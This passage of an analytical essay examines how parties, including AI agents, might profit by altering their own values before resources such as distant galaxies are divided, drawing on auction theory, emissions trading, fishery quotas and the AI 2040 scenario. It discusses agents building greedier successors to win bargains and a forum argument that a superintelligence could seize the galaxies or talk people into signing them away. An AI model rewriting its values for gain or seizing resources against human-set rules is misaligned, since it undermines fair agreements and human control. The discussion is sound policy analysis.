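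The changed party may not accept this. Suppose two agents, A and B, must split $100, their original values are linear in money, and $50 each is fair. B builds a successor that regards anything below $80 as a disaster, so it offers A $20 and won't negotiate. Under the policy in *Abadarian Trades*, A accepts with a probability just under 50/80, or 62.5%. The successor then wins slightly less than $50 on average, so B gains nothing, by its original values, from building it. But A averages only about $12.50, compared with $50 from an unmodified B and $20 if it always accepted the successor's offer. The policy works by deterring B from changing its values. If B has already changed, or didn't foresee A's reply, A bears most of the loss.

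To apply the policy, A has to know what B wanted on the baseline date and whether the agent it faces is B, a successor of B or a newcomer. Shlomi listed as an open problem how to deal with uncertainty about whether an agent's past self, or another agent, has altered its values. Kokotajlo answered with an example he called fictional but illustrative. In it, a French and a Russian AI can each work out in detail how the other came about and read leaked logs of the other's thoughts through every round of modification. Shlomi expected that agents who could see each other's histories and tried to bargain well could do so with existing theory.

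Without that much access, a party may still find it worthwhile to try passing off a new exponent as its original. If this fools an inspector one time in ten, A gets half the good that time and a third the other times. Unless the inspector can also impose a penalty, trying never reduces A's share.

Fixed preferences also bind people who change their minds for good reasons. Suppose that on the baseline date A would buy 75 units of land and 25 of water with its equal budget, and B the reverse, but A has since sincerely come to share B's tastes. If the auctioneer used present values, each party would get 50 units of each good. If the auctioneer used the old values, A would get mostly land, which it no longer much wants. By A's new values, that bundle is worth only as much as 33 units of each good. Both parties would then gain from trading, but at market prices A would still end up with only 37.5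 units of each good and B with 62.5.

An exception for sincere converts would not solve the problem, because a party that changes its values for gain is also sincere afterwards. The exception would have to depend on the motive for the change, which an inspector would have to find in the party's history. Moral progress raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. If a country had to bargain by the values it held in 1800, the agreement would serve many aims that its present citizens find abhorrent.

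A baseline also doesn't remove advantages that already existed on the baseline date. B was risk-neutral on that date, so it keeps two thirds of the good permanently. Without a baseline, A could have won half by becoming risk-neutral too. Similarly, a party that had always wanted all 100 units would keep the larger share that the equal-satisfaction rule gives it. A party's values on the baseline date don't show whether it had always been greedy or had made itself greedy the week before.

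### Fixing who owns what

A designer can avoid asking about original values by recording what each party owned on the baseline date and letting the parties trade from there. Economists call this an exchange economy. If everyone starts with an equal portion of every good, this is equivalent to giving them equal budgets. If the parties start with different goods, how much each party's goods are worth depends on prices, which depend on everyone's present values.

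Suppose the baseline gives A the 100 far galaxies and B the 100 near ones. As before, A wants only near galaxies, while B values all 200 equally. If both are honest, they swap one for one, so A gets everything it wants and B gets 50%. If B comes to value a far galaxy at only a fraction v of a near one, each far galaxy trades for v near ones, and A can get only 100v near galaxies for its 100 far ones.

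| Value B puts on a far galaxy | A's satisfaction, equal budgets | A's satisfaction, fixed ownership | B's satisfaction (old standard), equal budgets | B's satisfaction (old standard), fixed ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no change) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 10% | 72.5% | 95% |
| 0.01 | 50.5% | 1% | 74.75% | 99.5% |

With equal budgets, A can always buy half of the near galaxies. With fixed ownership it has no such protection, even though nobody has taken any of its galaxies. Refusing to sell doesn't help A, because A has no use for far galaxies and the changed B would not mind if there were no deal.

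B still gains by a factor of less than two. Polak (2018), in *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies*, proved that when parties own goods instead of fixed budgets, the incentive ratio is infinite without further restrictions. This holds even for linear, Leontief and Cobb–Douglas utilities, which all have low limits under fixed budgets.

His Cobb–Douglas example has two parties, A and B. A owns all 100 units of land and B owns all 100 units of water. A's true utility is the square root of L × W, so it would spend half its income on each good. B would spend only 1% of its income on land. If land costs one token a unit, an honest A has an income of 100 tokens, keeps 50 units of land and spends 50 tokens on water. B buys the other 50 units of land for 50 tokens. That is 1% of B's income, so B's income must be 5,000 tokens and water must cost 50 tokens a unit. A's 50 tokens therefore buy one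 unit of water, and its utility is √(50 × 1), or about 7.

Now A claims to want only land. It keeps all 100 units, so B can't buy any. Since B always spends 1% of its income on land, its income must be zero, which means water is free. Polak's equilibrium gives all the water to A, whose true utility rises to 100, about 14 times what it was. If B would spend a fraction ε of its income on land, A's true utility is multiplied by √(2/ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

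This result depends on A getting the free water. A has claimed not to want any, and B has no reason to keep it, because without land B's utility is zero however much water it has. Any division of the water is therefore an equilibrium. If B keeps it all, A ends up with 100 units of land and no water, which is worth nothing by A's true values, so the lie that could have multiplied A's utility by 14 reduces it to zero instead.

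If A had admitted to even a slight interest in water, there would have been only one equilibrium and A would have gained much less. If A claims that it would spend a fraction a of its income on land, it keeps 100a units of land and gets one unit of water, whatever a is. Its utility is √(2a) times what it would get by reporting honestly, so it can gain at most about 41%.

Polak's definition of the ratio compares a party's worst equilibrium when it is honest with its best equilibrium after it lies, so a switch between equilibria can count as a gain from manipulation. In his Leontief example, the supposedly false report is the same as the true one, and the whole gain comes from moving to a different equilibrium. He acknowledges that in his linear example the choice of equilibrium may matter more than anything the party does.

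With Cobb–Douglas utilities, the ratio is limited again if every party owns some of every good and somebody wants each good. For two goods the limit is again about 1.44. For three or more, Polak proves that the ratio can't exceed the number of goods, and gives a three-good example where it is about 1.50, slightly above the limit for fixed budgets. The infinite ratios are therefore weak evidence that manipulation would be unlimited in practice. The galaxy example is a better reason to avoid fixing ownership, because its equilibrium is unique and A still loses nearly everything.

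### Fixing the size of each share

A budget fixed on the baseline date doesn't shrink when a rival's tastes change. Chen and colleagues' limits on manipulation also hold for unequal budgets.

Governments have fixed shares in this way for pollution. Under a cap-and-trade system, a government limits total emissions, and firms need a permit for each tonne they emit. The government may give out some permits free in proportion to past emissions, which is called grandfathering. Firms can trade permits, so even a firm with free permits pays for each extra tonne, either by buying another permit or by giving up the chance to sell one. As a result, under certain conditions, the final distribution of permits among firms doesn't depend on who gets them at the start. Hahn and Stavins call this the independence property in *The Effect of Allowance Allocations on Cap-and-Trade System Performance*. When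 it holds, a government can decide who deserves free permits without changing who emits.

In Europe's carbon market, member states gave out free permits until 2012, but from 2013 most power producers had to buy theirs. As Coiffard, Deperrois and colleagues (2024) explain in their *Replication Study of "Coase and cap-an-trade" (Zaklan 2023)*, ten countries could continue to hand out free permits, so their firms serve as a comparison group. Zaklan (2023), in *Coase and Cap-and-Trade*, found that emissions didn't depend on free permits, both for the sector as a whole and for larger emitters. Firms that lost their free permits bought more permits. Small emitters may be an exception, perhaps because trading is costly for them, but they account for little of total emissions. The study is good evidence that a share which doesn't respond to present behaviour doesn't affect that behaviour. It doesn't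 test whether firms had polluted more in the hope of larger shares.

### When the date may move

Such hopes matter if the government may later replace the baseline with a more recent one. Let p be today's permit price and P the price in the next period. Suppose that with probability q the government will then give each firm λ free permits for every tonne it emits today. Leaving interest aside, an extra tonne costs the firm

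p − qλP.

If both prices are €20, λ is 0.5 and the update is certain, the firm pays €20 for each tonne it emits but earns future permits worth €10, so its effective cost is €10 a tonne. It will skip any measure that costs more than €10 per tonne cut, even if the measure costs less than the €20 market price. If the chance of an update is 40%, the effective cost is €16.

Lange and Böhringer (2003), in *On the Design of Optimal Grandfathering Schemes for Emission Allowances*, analysed updating in a two-period model. If firms trade on a large outside market and can't affect its price, the best rule for allocating free permits in the second period must ignore everything the firm did in the first. In a closed system, where the cap sets the price, the best rule can allocate permits partly in proportion to each firm's first-period emissions, but must ignore its output.

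The difference comes from the permit price. In a closed system, total emissions can't rise, so firms that want to earn future permits bid against each other for today's. In the example where the update is certain, today's price rises from €20 to €30. After the €10 reward, a tonne costs €20 again, and each firm emits as much as it would have without the update. If firms buy permits on an outside market, the price stays at €20 and they emit more. Böhringer and Lange (2003), in *Economic Implications of Alternative Allocation Schemes for Emission Allowances*, found that rewarding emissions in this case is a particularly expensive way to protect energy-intensive industries when permit prices are high, because the country spends heavily on imported permits when it could have been selling permits.

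The closed system is little help against changes of values. In that system, a higher permit price cancels the reward for polluting, because a firm has to buy a scarce permit for every tonne that counts towards its future share. A party that becomes greedier to earn a larger share doesn't have to buy anything, so no price rises to offset its reward.

The problem can arise without an explicit updating formula. *Trading for the future* (Harstad and Eskeland, 2010) considers a regulator who will want to give more permits to firms that appear to need them. Firms foresee this and buy permits to look needy, which pushes the price above the cost of cutting emissions and makes the market inefficient. The 2007 working-paper version recommends that a government not use tradable permits for important environmental problems unless it can commit not to intervene. Banning trade can be better if firms are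 similar, permits are valuable and the government redistributes them often. A well-meaning promise to help whoever turns out to need more therefore has much the same effect as a moving baseline.

A promise to base shares on past behaviour can be broken, as happened with farm subsidies in the United States. A 1996 law tied each farmer's payments to what the farm had planted in 1991–95, so that present planting would no longer affect them. In 2002 a new law let farmers update to more recent acreage, and they could reasonably expect another update later. *Decoupled Farm Payments and the Role of Base Acreage and Yield Updating* (Bhaskar and Beghin, 2010) models a risk-averse farmer who grows one crop. In the model, going from no chance of an update to a certain one raises the farmer's best acreage by 6.25% and the yield by 0.134%.

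These figures are calculated, and the real effect is hard to measure. According to Young, Skully and colleagues, in *Economic Analysis of Base Acre and Payment Yield Designations*, it depends on how likely an update is, when it would come, what it would count, how heavily farmers discount the future and what the extra payments would be worth. Researchers also have to guess what farmers expect politicians to do. A small response from farmers wouldn't imply a small response from parties that can change their values, because planting another field takes money and land, which changing values may not.

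### A date in the past

If announcing a date would lead people to make changes before it, officials can choose one that has already passed. They did this for halibut and sablefish off Alaska, and fishermen who lost out sued the government. The decision by the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, in *Alliance Against IFQs v. Brown* (1996) describes how officials chose the date and what they hoped to prevent.

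Anyone could fish these waters, and a fish belonged to whoever caught it, so boats raced each other. By the end, the halibut season in many areas lasted only 24 hours. The government replaced the race with individual quotas, which give each holder a fixed percentage of the catch allowed that year. Quotas went only to people who had owned or leased a boat that landed halibut or sablefish in 1988, 1989 or 1990, and each quota's size depended on the person's catches between 1984 and 1990. Quotas can be sold, so everyone else has to buy from those who qualified.

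The regional fishery council started work on the plan in 1990, but the final rule did not appear until November 1993. The council said it had not counted later years because, if fishing in 1991 had earned quota, newcomers would have entered and existing boats would have fished harder, worsening the overcapacity the plan was meant to reduce. Extending the period would also have rewarded people who fished more in 1991 in the hope of an extension, and could have damaged the council's credibility with those who had believed the period would not be extended.

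The law required officials to take account of "present participation" in the fishery. The plaintiffs pointed out that someone who last fished in 1988 qualified, while someone who fished only from 1991 to 1993 did not. One plaintiff had fished for halibut in 1975, from 1977 to 1987 and again in 1992, but had spent the three qualifying years catching salmon elsewhere. Crew members received nothing, partly because their shares were hard to document, while some boat owners who had probably never fished received quotas. The government had also missed deadlines, taking 379 days for a step that the law limited to 110. The judges called the case troubling and said that the delay "pushed the limits of reasonableness", but they upheld the date because the alternative would have encouraged the speculative fishing that the scheme was meant to stop.

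Neither the officials nor the court measured how much speculation the date prevented, so the case supports the reasoning more than it shows the size of the effect. The date also left some room for speculation, because fishing in 1990 still counted. Anyone who followed the council's early discussions that year could have tried to catch extra fish, although counting seven years of catches limited how much one season could add to their share.

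Even catch records were hard to use. CFEC, the Alaskan commission that licenses commercial fishing, later studied which of the boats that fished between 1991 and 1994 had received quotas. Its researchers had to combine several databases, sometimes looked up names and dates of birth by hand, and warned that they might have misclassified some operations. Government officials had similar trouble handing out the quotas, because the files did not always show whether a boat's owner or its leaseholder deserved credit for a catch.

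### When a baseline helps

Fixing shares as of a baseline date can remove the reason to change values only if the date passes before the parties expect it to matter. If a government announces that shares will depend on what parties want next January, they have until then to make themselves as greedy as they can, and the rule will preserve whatever they gain. Parties may also anticipate that a later scheme will use a date that has already passed by then. A firm that expects a future scheme to reward past emissions has a reason not to cut its emissions now, even if nobody has proposed such a scheme yet.

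The parties must also believe that the date will not be changed, which becomes harder as the date recedes into the past. An earlier date leaves less room for manipulation but excludes more people who arrived later or changed course, and they all have a reason to press for a new date. The judges in the Alaskan case noted that even in 2005 the quotas would depend on fishing before 1991. Making quotas tradable reduces this pressure a little, because newcomers with money can buy them, but the payment goes to those who qualified.

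It also matters what the baseline records. Past catches, carbon emissions and membership lists leave some trace that outsiders can check, while few people could prove what they wanted ten years ago. Using such records also avoids rewarding people who were already greedy on the baseline date, unless their greed produced the record, as it might for a boat owner who had always fished hardest. The lack of any such record is a difficulty for proposals to divide distant galaxies, since nobody has a history of using them.

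Even a credible past date based on such records fixes only how much a party can spend. If a census taken a century earlier had set the budgets in the galaxy market, B could still gain by losing interest in far galaxies today.

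## Do equal splits of identical claims close the remaining gap?

B gains by losing interest in far galaxies because its demand affects their price. Banning trade removes that price. Suppose a designer gives A and B each 50 near and 50 far galaxies and forbids them to trade. B holds the same 100 galaxies whatever it wants, so neither lying about its values nor changing them can get it more. The designer doesn't need to inspect anyone's mind, find prices or check old records.

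The drawback of equal slices is that they can waste resources. A wants only near galaxies, so half its share is useless to it, and both parties get 50% of what they want. If they swapped A's far galaxies for B's near ones, A would get 100% and B would still have 50%. The waste can be much larger with more parties whose tastes differ. If ten parties each want a different one of ten goods, an equal slice of everything gives each party 10% of what it wants, while trade would give each 100%. If they all want the same things in the same proportions, equal slices waste nothing.

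### Letting the owners trade

The designer could hand out equal slices and then let the owners trade. Suppose B values a far galaxy at a fraction v of a near one, so that far galaxies trade at that rate. A sells its 50 far galaxies for 50v near ones and ends up with 50 + 50v near galaxies, the same number it could buy with 100 tokens in the galaxy market. Identical slices are worth the same at any prices, so every party has the same amount to spend, and competitive trade leads to the equal-budget equilibrium. B can therefore still gain by coming to care little for far galaxies.

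Suppose the two owners bargain by Nash's rule instead of trading at a market price, with their slices as the disagreement point. If A hands over its far galaxies for x near ones, A gains x and B gains 50v − x, where v is the value B puts on a far galaxy, measured in near ones. The product of the gains is largest when x is 25v. An honest B, with v = 1, then gets 62.5% of what it wants and A gets 75%. If B comes to value a far galaxy at a hundredth of a near one, B gets 74.9% by its old values and A gets 50.25%. Bargaining gives an honest B more than the market does, but B still gains by changing its values.

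### Why no trading rule has everything

A better trading rule can't solve the problem completely. Leonid Hurwicz showed in *On Informationally Decentralized Systems* (1972) that when two parties trade two goods and may have any of a wide range of ordinary preferences, no rule can be strategyproof and Pareto efficient while also leaving each party at least as well off as before trading.

The galaxy example shows why. Suppose a rule had all three properties and each party started with 50 galaxies of each kind.

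- If A claims that a far galaxy is worth 0.99 of a near one, its slice is worth 99.5 near galaxies by that claim. B values both kinds equally, so an efficient rule gives A near galaxies before any far ones. A must therefore get at least 99.5 near galaxies.
- If B claims that a far galaxy is worth 0.01 of a near one, its slice is worth 50.5 near galaxies by that claim. An efficient rule gives B all the far galaxies, because A doesn't want them, but they count for only one. B must therefore get at least 49.5 near galaxies as well, or 149.5 galaxies in all.

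If neither party can gain by lying, then when both are honest, A must get at least 99.5 near galaxies and B at least 149.5 galaxies of either kind. That would take 249 galaxies, and there are only 200.

A designer therefore has to give something up. The market is not strategyproof. Letting A choose first is strategyproof and efficient, and it works well in this example because A takes the near galaxies and leaves B the far ones. But if A wanted everything, B would get nothing. The other options do not guarantee efficiency, and the simplest of them is a ban on trade.

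The impossibility depends on how widely preferences can vary. Brânzei and colleagues mention a rule called Dominant Resource Fairness, which equalises the parties' shares of whichever resource each needs most. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule if everyone needs resources in fixed proportions, as computing jobs do. A party with such needs won't give up memory for extra processor time it can't use, so it has little to gain from shifting the terms of trade. The rule doesn't help with galaxies, because B will accept one kind in place of the other.

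### Swaps at a fixed rate

A designer can allow some trade without letting the parties influence the exchange rate. The designer announces a rate, each party says how much it would like to swap at that rate, and they swap the smaller of the two amounts. Neither party can change the rate or make the other swap more than it wants to, so both do best by answering honestly.

A offers to swap all 50 of its far galaxies for B's near ones, at a rate of one for one. An honest B is equally happy with either kind, so it can accept, which gives A 100% and B 50%. If B comes to prefer near galaxies, it refuses the swap and keeps its original share, which is still worth 50% by its old values, so it gains nothing by changing them.

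However, if B refuses, A loses half its galaxies and B loses nothing. B could therefore threaten to refuse unless A gives it something extra. A rate slightly in B's favour makes the threat less credible. If A gets nine near galaxies for every ten far ones, A ends up with 95% and B with 52.5%, so B would lose by refusing.

Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson showed in *Strategy-Proof Exchange* (1995) that, under some technical conditions, strategyproof trade can't be much more flexible than this. The parties may trade only in a limited number of proportions that the designer has fixed in advance. They also found that such trade is inefficient and remains so as the economy grows. In a market, by contrast, one party's gain from lying usually shrinks as more parties join, so fixed rates are most attractive when there are only a few parties or a few large blocs.

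The designer also has to choose the right rate. This is what happens at different rates if B really does value the two kinds equally:

| Near galaxies paid for each far one | A's satisfaction | B's satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 55% | 72.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 50% | 50% |

If the rate is too low, B gets some of what A would have gained. If it is even slightly too high, B refuses and the whole gain disappears. A cautious designer would therefore set the rate a little low.

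The rows for 0.1 and 0.5 show the same divisions that B could get in the market by changing its values to match those rates. Fixing the rate moves this power from B to whoever chooses the rate, so the parties have a reason to lobby that person instead. If the designer sets the rate by asking B what a far galaxy is worth, B has a reason to give a low figure, as in the market.

A designer who doesn't ask B about its values has to guess the rate. Suppose B's true value for a far galaxy is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With a rate of 0.5, B accepts half the time, and A's satisfaction averages 62.5%, compared with the 75% it would average in a market with an honest B.

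Even when both sides accept the rate, there can be too many parties on one side of the trade. Suppose three parties have A's tastes and one has B's, and each receives 25 galaxies of each kind. At one for one, the three As would like to swap all 75 of their far galaxies, but B has only 25 near ones to give. Each A ends up with 33.3 near galaxies and 16.7 far ones that it has no use for, while B ends up with 50 far galaxies. In a market, the price of a far galaxy would fall to a third of the price of a near one. The As would still get 33.3 near galaxies each, but B would get all 100 far ones.

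### Withholding part of the resources

The Partial Allocation mechanism of Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2013), which withholds part of each party's equal-budget bundle, does no better than a ban on trade if A and B are honest. The table compares it with the other rules. "After" means after B has come to value a far galaxy at a hundredth of a near one. B's satisfaction is measured by its old values.

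| Rule | A, before | B, before | A, after | B, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal slices, no trade | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Equal slices and a market | 100% | 50% | 50.5% | 74.75% |
| Swaps at one for one | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Partial Allocation | 50% | 50% | 25% | 38% |

If the parties have the same tastes, withholding is worse than a plain split. Suppose A and B both value all 200 galaxies equally. The equal-budget division gives each of them 100. Each party's presence halves what the other could have had alone, so each keeps only half its bundle, and 100 galaxies go to nobody. With n parties with the same tastes, each keeps a fraction ((n − 1)/n)^(n − 1) of its bundle. The fraction is 39% for ten parties and falls towards the guaranteed minimum of 37% as more join.

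Withholding does much better when tastes differ. In the example with ten parties and ten goods, no party's presence reduces what the others get, so every party keeps its whole bundle and gets 100%, compared with 10% from untradable slices.

Brânzei and colleagues say that leaving goods unallocated makes the mechanism unusable in many real settings. The designer would have to leave the withheld galaxies empty, or give them to someone outside the division, even though some of the parties would want them. If the parties expected the designer to give in later and share them out, the mechanism would no longer be strategyproof.

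### What makes two claims identical?

Unlike company shares, claims to "one galaxy" aren't fungible if their owners care which galaxy they get. Some people might value a galaxy 10 billion light-years away as much as one 5 million light-years away, while others might much prefer the closer one or care little for either compared with the Earth. Because the universe is expanding, probes could reach the most distant galaxies only after those galaxies had lost contact with the Earth for good. An owner who wants to exchange ideas with the rest of civilisation has little use for such a galaxy, but one who only wants happy people to live there may not mind.

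Time of arrival matters in the same way. An impatient owner prefers a galaxy that probes can reach sooner, and a party could change how patient it is. B could become impatient and get distant galaxies in exchange for little, just as it did by losing interest in far ones.

Giving everyone an equal fraction of every galaxy would make claims identical whatever their owners want. With ten billion owners and at least 100 billion stars in a galaxy like the Milky Way, each owner would get at least ten of its stars. These shares are equal in the strict sense of the galaxy example, but each owner's stars would be scattered over billions of galaxies.

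A lottery is more practical. Each claim is a ticket for a galaxy that the designer will draw at random. Before the draw, all tickets are interchangeable, so nobody has a reason to swap them and there are no relative prices to influence. After the draw, one owner holds a near galaxy and another a far one. They will want to trade, and B's values affect the terms.

A third method gives each owner the same number of points and requires, say, half as many for a far galaxy as for a near one. This is equivalent to setting a fixed rate between the two, so it has the same problems when the rate is wrong.

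### AI 2040

In a fictional story on the website of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, humanity leaves alone any galaxy with even a 1% chance of developing advanced life and divides the remaining area equally among the Earth's twelve billion inhabitants. These equal areas are identical claims only for people who don't care where their area is.

A more detailed proposal accompanies *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took part in the discussion of *Abadarian Trades*, co-wrote the scenario. In it, the United States and China act to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

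An epilogue and a supplement on space governance cover the division of the galaxies. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the scenario, explains that the team put it there because they worried that policymakers in Washington would be put off by a discussion of which kind of auction should divide the galaxies.

A critical reply posted on a forum the same month describes the design, in which people receive claims to space resources and may sell them, including for assets on Earth. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it calls even this somewhat paternalistic. It also considers releasing the resources in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. The epilogue accepts that some people will buy up others' galaxies, and that wealth from before advanced AI will affect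 who ends up with what.

If owners can trade their claims for other assets, their budgets are no longer equal. Suppose ten people each receive claims to 10% of the galaxies, but one of them also owns 91% of the property on Earth and the other nine own 1% each. If everyone's utility is the square root of the product of their percentages of the galaxies and of the Earth, trade gives the rich person 50.5% of both and everyone else 5.5% of both. Everyone is better off by their own values than they would be without trade, but the rich person now owns about half the galaxies despite starting with the same claims as everyone else.

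Estimates of what a claim would sell for are very uncertain. One rough calculation on a forum puts the world's assets at about $500 trillion and the reachable universe at about 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way. If all the galaxies were worth as much as everything on Earth, each would be worth $25,000 in today's money. An equal share for each of eight billion people would be two and a half galaxies, worth about $62,500. One reader of *AI 2040* doubted that there is enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority of owners to sell.

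A waiting period gives owners time to reconsider before they sell, but B can still move prices once trade begins if it keeps its new values until then.

Staged release limits how much a party can win by changing its values once, and it lets a designer correct a bad exchange rate before the next stage. But it gives the parties a reason to change their values again before each stage. And if each stage is divided equally among the people alive at the time, someone can get more by making many copies of themselves. When a reader pointed this out, the critic suggested counting the clones of one entity as a single entity.

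Another part of the epilogue makes shares depend on conduct by setting aside 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically. If one person in a hundred qualified and everyone split the remaining 90% equally, an altruist would get about twelve times as much as anyone else. A bonus that large might make more people altruistic, which could be good, but it would also reward people for changing their values or pretending to. The critic thinks such a scheme would be unusually easy to game.

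### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic wants to make the shares inalienable, so that an owner can't sell them, pledge them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. In the United States, people can't sell their organs or sign away their Social Security benefits. To show what happens without such limits, the critic cites the privatisation of Russian industry after the fall of the Soviet Union. Ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control.

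The critic mainly argues that a larger share means a longer life. A thousand galaxies can supply about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, and so perhaps a thousand times as many years of conscious experience. On this view, someone who sells a galaxy is selling most of their future. The critic also argues that people who expect pre-AI wealth to permanently fix their position will take reckless risks to get rich first, and may fight safety measures that would delay them.

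Inalienable shares are equal slices without trade, so a party gains nothing by changing its values. They also have the same drawback. In the example with ten people, banning sales would reduce both the rich person's utility and the others' by about 40%. That calculation assumes that everyone sells wisely, and the Russian case is evidence that many people don't. The critic doubts that shares would go to waste, because almost everyone would find some use for one, such as mining it and sending the output home. This doesn't help A, which has no use for far galaxies, and nothing can be sent back from galaxies that have lost contact with the Earth.

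The ban would also be hard to enforce, because people can trade without transferring ownership. A could use its far galaxies for B's purposes while B used its near ones for A's. The terms would depend on what each wanted, so B could get better terms by caring less about far galaxies. To prevent this, someone would have to monitor how owners use their shares and why.

The critic's second proposal is staged allocation, in which people would divide everything within 1,000 light-years now, and later generations would assign each further shell of 1,000 light-years through "some future competition or civic process". The next shell alone has seven times the volume of the first sphere, so most of the space would remain unassigned for a long time. But a competition rewards whatever qualities help people win, and those may include particular values.

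### Would anyone respect the claims?

Another forum post objects that such property rights would not survive the arrival of superintelligence. Property, it argues, depends on someone with the power to enforce it, and a superintelligence would have more power than any government. It could take the galaxies or persuade people to sign them away. Several superintelligences might respect one another's property but not anyone else's. Even a benevolent one would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when it was built.

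In the discussion, defenders of property rights replied that AI systems may follow the rules that companies and governments give them, that the people in charge have a stake in the existing order, and that there may be little time to replace it. Nobody can test either prediction in advance. But the point about a benevolent superintelligence applies mainly to shares that reflect old wealth. An equal split doesn't depend on who owned what, so such a system would have more reason to keep it.

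Distance is a problem even if everyone starts out willing to respect the claims. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if one settlement conquered a neighbouring galaxy, others might take millions of years to find out and respond. It builds on a suggestion in the *AI 2040* supplement that every probe should carry a superintelligent guard to stop the new colony from seizing others' resources. The guard would keep enough power to overrule everyone in its star system, but it would enforce only a narrow code.

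Forethought acknowledges that a flaw shared by all the guards could be disastrous, and that a badly chosen code could become permanent. It would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the guards could not enforce anything else.

Under the plan, guards could also enforce voluntary contracts between star systems. In one of Forethought's examples, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl uses some of his resources to produce pleasure, as Andy wants, and Andy runs copies of Earl in return. Without a guard, Earl might keep his side of the bargain for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated. That risk would discourage many such deals, so distance would prevent some of the trade that a ban would. Guards that enforced contracts would make the deals safer, and the owners of inalienable shares could then effectively trade through these contracts.

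## What if a party cares how others use their shares?

The market models in the earlier sections assume that each party cares only about its own bundle, so they can't account for Andy paying Earl to produce pleasure in a place Andy will never visit. Many moral values don't fit that assumption. Someone who thinks that eating meat is wrong cares what other people eat, and someone who thinks that suffering is bad cares about it wherever it happens.

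When parties have values like these, an equal-budget equilibrium may no longer be Pareto efficient. Suppose A can use its share in two ways, one worth 10 to A in money and the other 9. B would lose 4 from the first use and nothing from the second. If B paid A 2 to switch, both would be better off. But the market price of A's share is the same whatever A does with it, so prices alone give A no reason to switch. Economists call B's loss an externality, an effect on someone who has no part in the decision.

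### Moral trade

The parties can still make a deal of their own. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering and gives only about $100 a year to poverty charities. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty but eats meat, because it is a bit more convenient and he thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that she will give 1% of her income and he will become a vegetarian. By changing his diet, Paul gets several hundred dollars a year to the poor, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Ord calls this moral trade, which he defines as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views.

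The default is what Victoria and Paul would do without a deal. Victoria owns her money and Paul decides what he eats, so each can refuse any arrangement they like less than the default. Usually several arrangements are acceptable to both. Victoria might give 0.5% of her income, or 3%, and Ord leaves the choice among them to bargaining theory.

Like the default, a preference-independent entitlement fixes the disagreement point but not how the parties divide the gains from later deals. That division depends on what they want. If Victoria cared more about animals, Paul could hold out for 3%, so she has a reason to seem less concerned than she is.

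Paul has a similar reason to hide any sympathy for animals, because Victoria would be wasting her money if he had been about to give up meat anyway. Ord calls the confidence she needs "counterfactual trust". Receipts or escrow can show whether someone has kept a promise, but not what they would have done without the deal. Paul may not know this himself. Ord thinks the problem is smallest when the deal is short and the parties are friends.

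### Who has to pay whom?

A party can also acquire a moral objection to be compensated for dropping it. Suppose A wants to use its share in a way that is worth 10 to A and makes no difference to B. B then adopts an aversion to that use, so that it would be worth −4 to B.

If B can veto the use, A has to buy B's consent. B won't accept less than 4, and A won't pay more than 10. If they split the gain equally, as under Nash's rule, A pays 7. B didn't mind the use under its original values, so by those values the whole 7 is profit.

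If B has no veto, A goes ahead, because B would have to pay at least 10 to stop A and stopping A is worth only 4 to B. B gets no payment and has to put up with something it has taught itself to dislike. A stronger aversion makes matters worse. If stopping A were worth 14 to B, B would pay A between 10 and 14 to stop, and by its original values it would get nothing for the money.

The table shows what B receives under four different rights, assuming the parties always split the gain from a deal equally. Under its original values, B cares only about the money.

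| B's right over A's use | No aversion | Aversion worth 4 | Aversion worth 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto for any reason | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Veto only if the use harms B | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Compensation for harm | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | −12 |

The parties' shares are the same size in every row, so whether adopting an aversion is profitable depends on what a right allows as well as on its size. A veto that B can use only if it suffers harm rewards the change more than an unconditional veto does, though it may sound more reasonable. With the conditional veto, B goes from nothing to 7 instead of from 5 to 7. In the first three rows, the most profitable aversion is worth just under 10 and gets B nearly everything that A gains. If the aversion is worth more than 10, A gives up the use and pays B nothing.

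Vetoes do more damage when many parties hold them. Suppose ten parties can each block A's use, and none of them originally minds it. Each can raise the payment it receives by adopting an aversion. But if all ten adopt aversions worth 1.5, A would have to pay them at least 15 for a use worth 10, so A drops the plan and nobody gains.

If B has no veto, A has a reason to change its values instead. Suppose B has always had the aversion worth 4, and A has no interest in the use. If A comes to value the use at 3, B will pay A between 3 and 4 to prevent it. By its original values, A is then being paid to give up something it never wanted. Ord mentions a man who thinks animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that such incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he doubts that they would make things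 worse overall, because people would stop making offers they believed did harm. That reply is weaker when many people make offers separately, because each offer may do some good by itself while the general expectation of offers tempts more people to start eating meat.

### Goods that many parties want a little

Sometimes many parties want the same thing to exist, wherever it is and whoever pays for it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) uses Paul Christiano's term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries. An earlier forum post, *moral public goods*, describes an imaginary kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble would like all the nobles to give to the peasants, but none finds it worthwhile to give alone.

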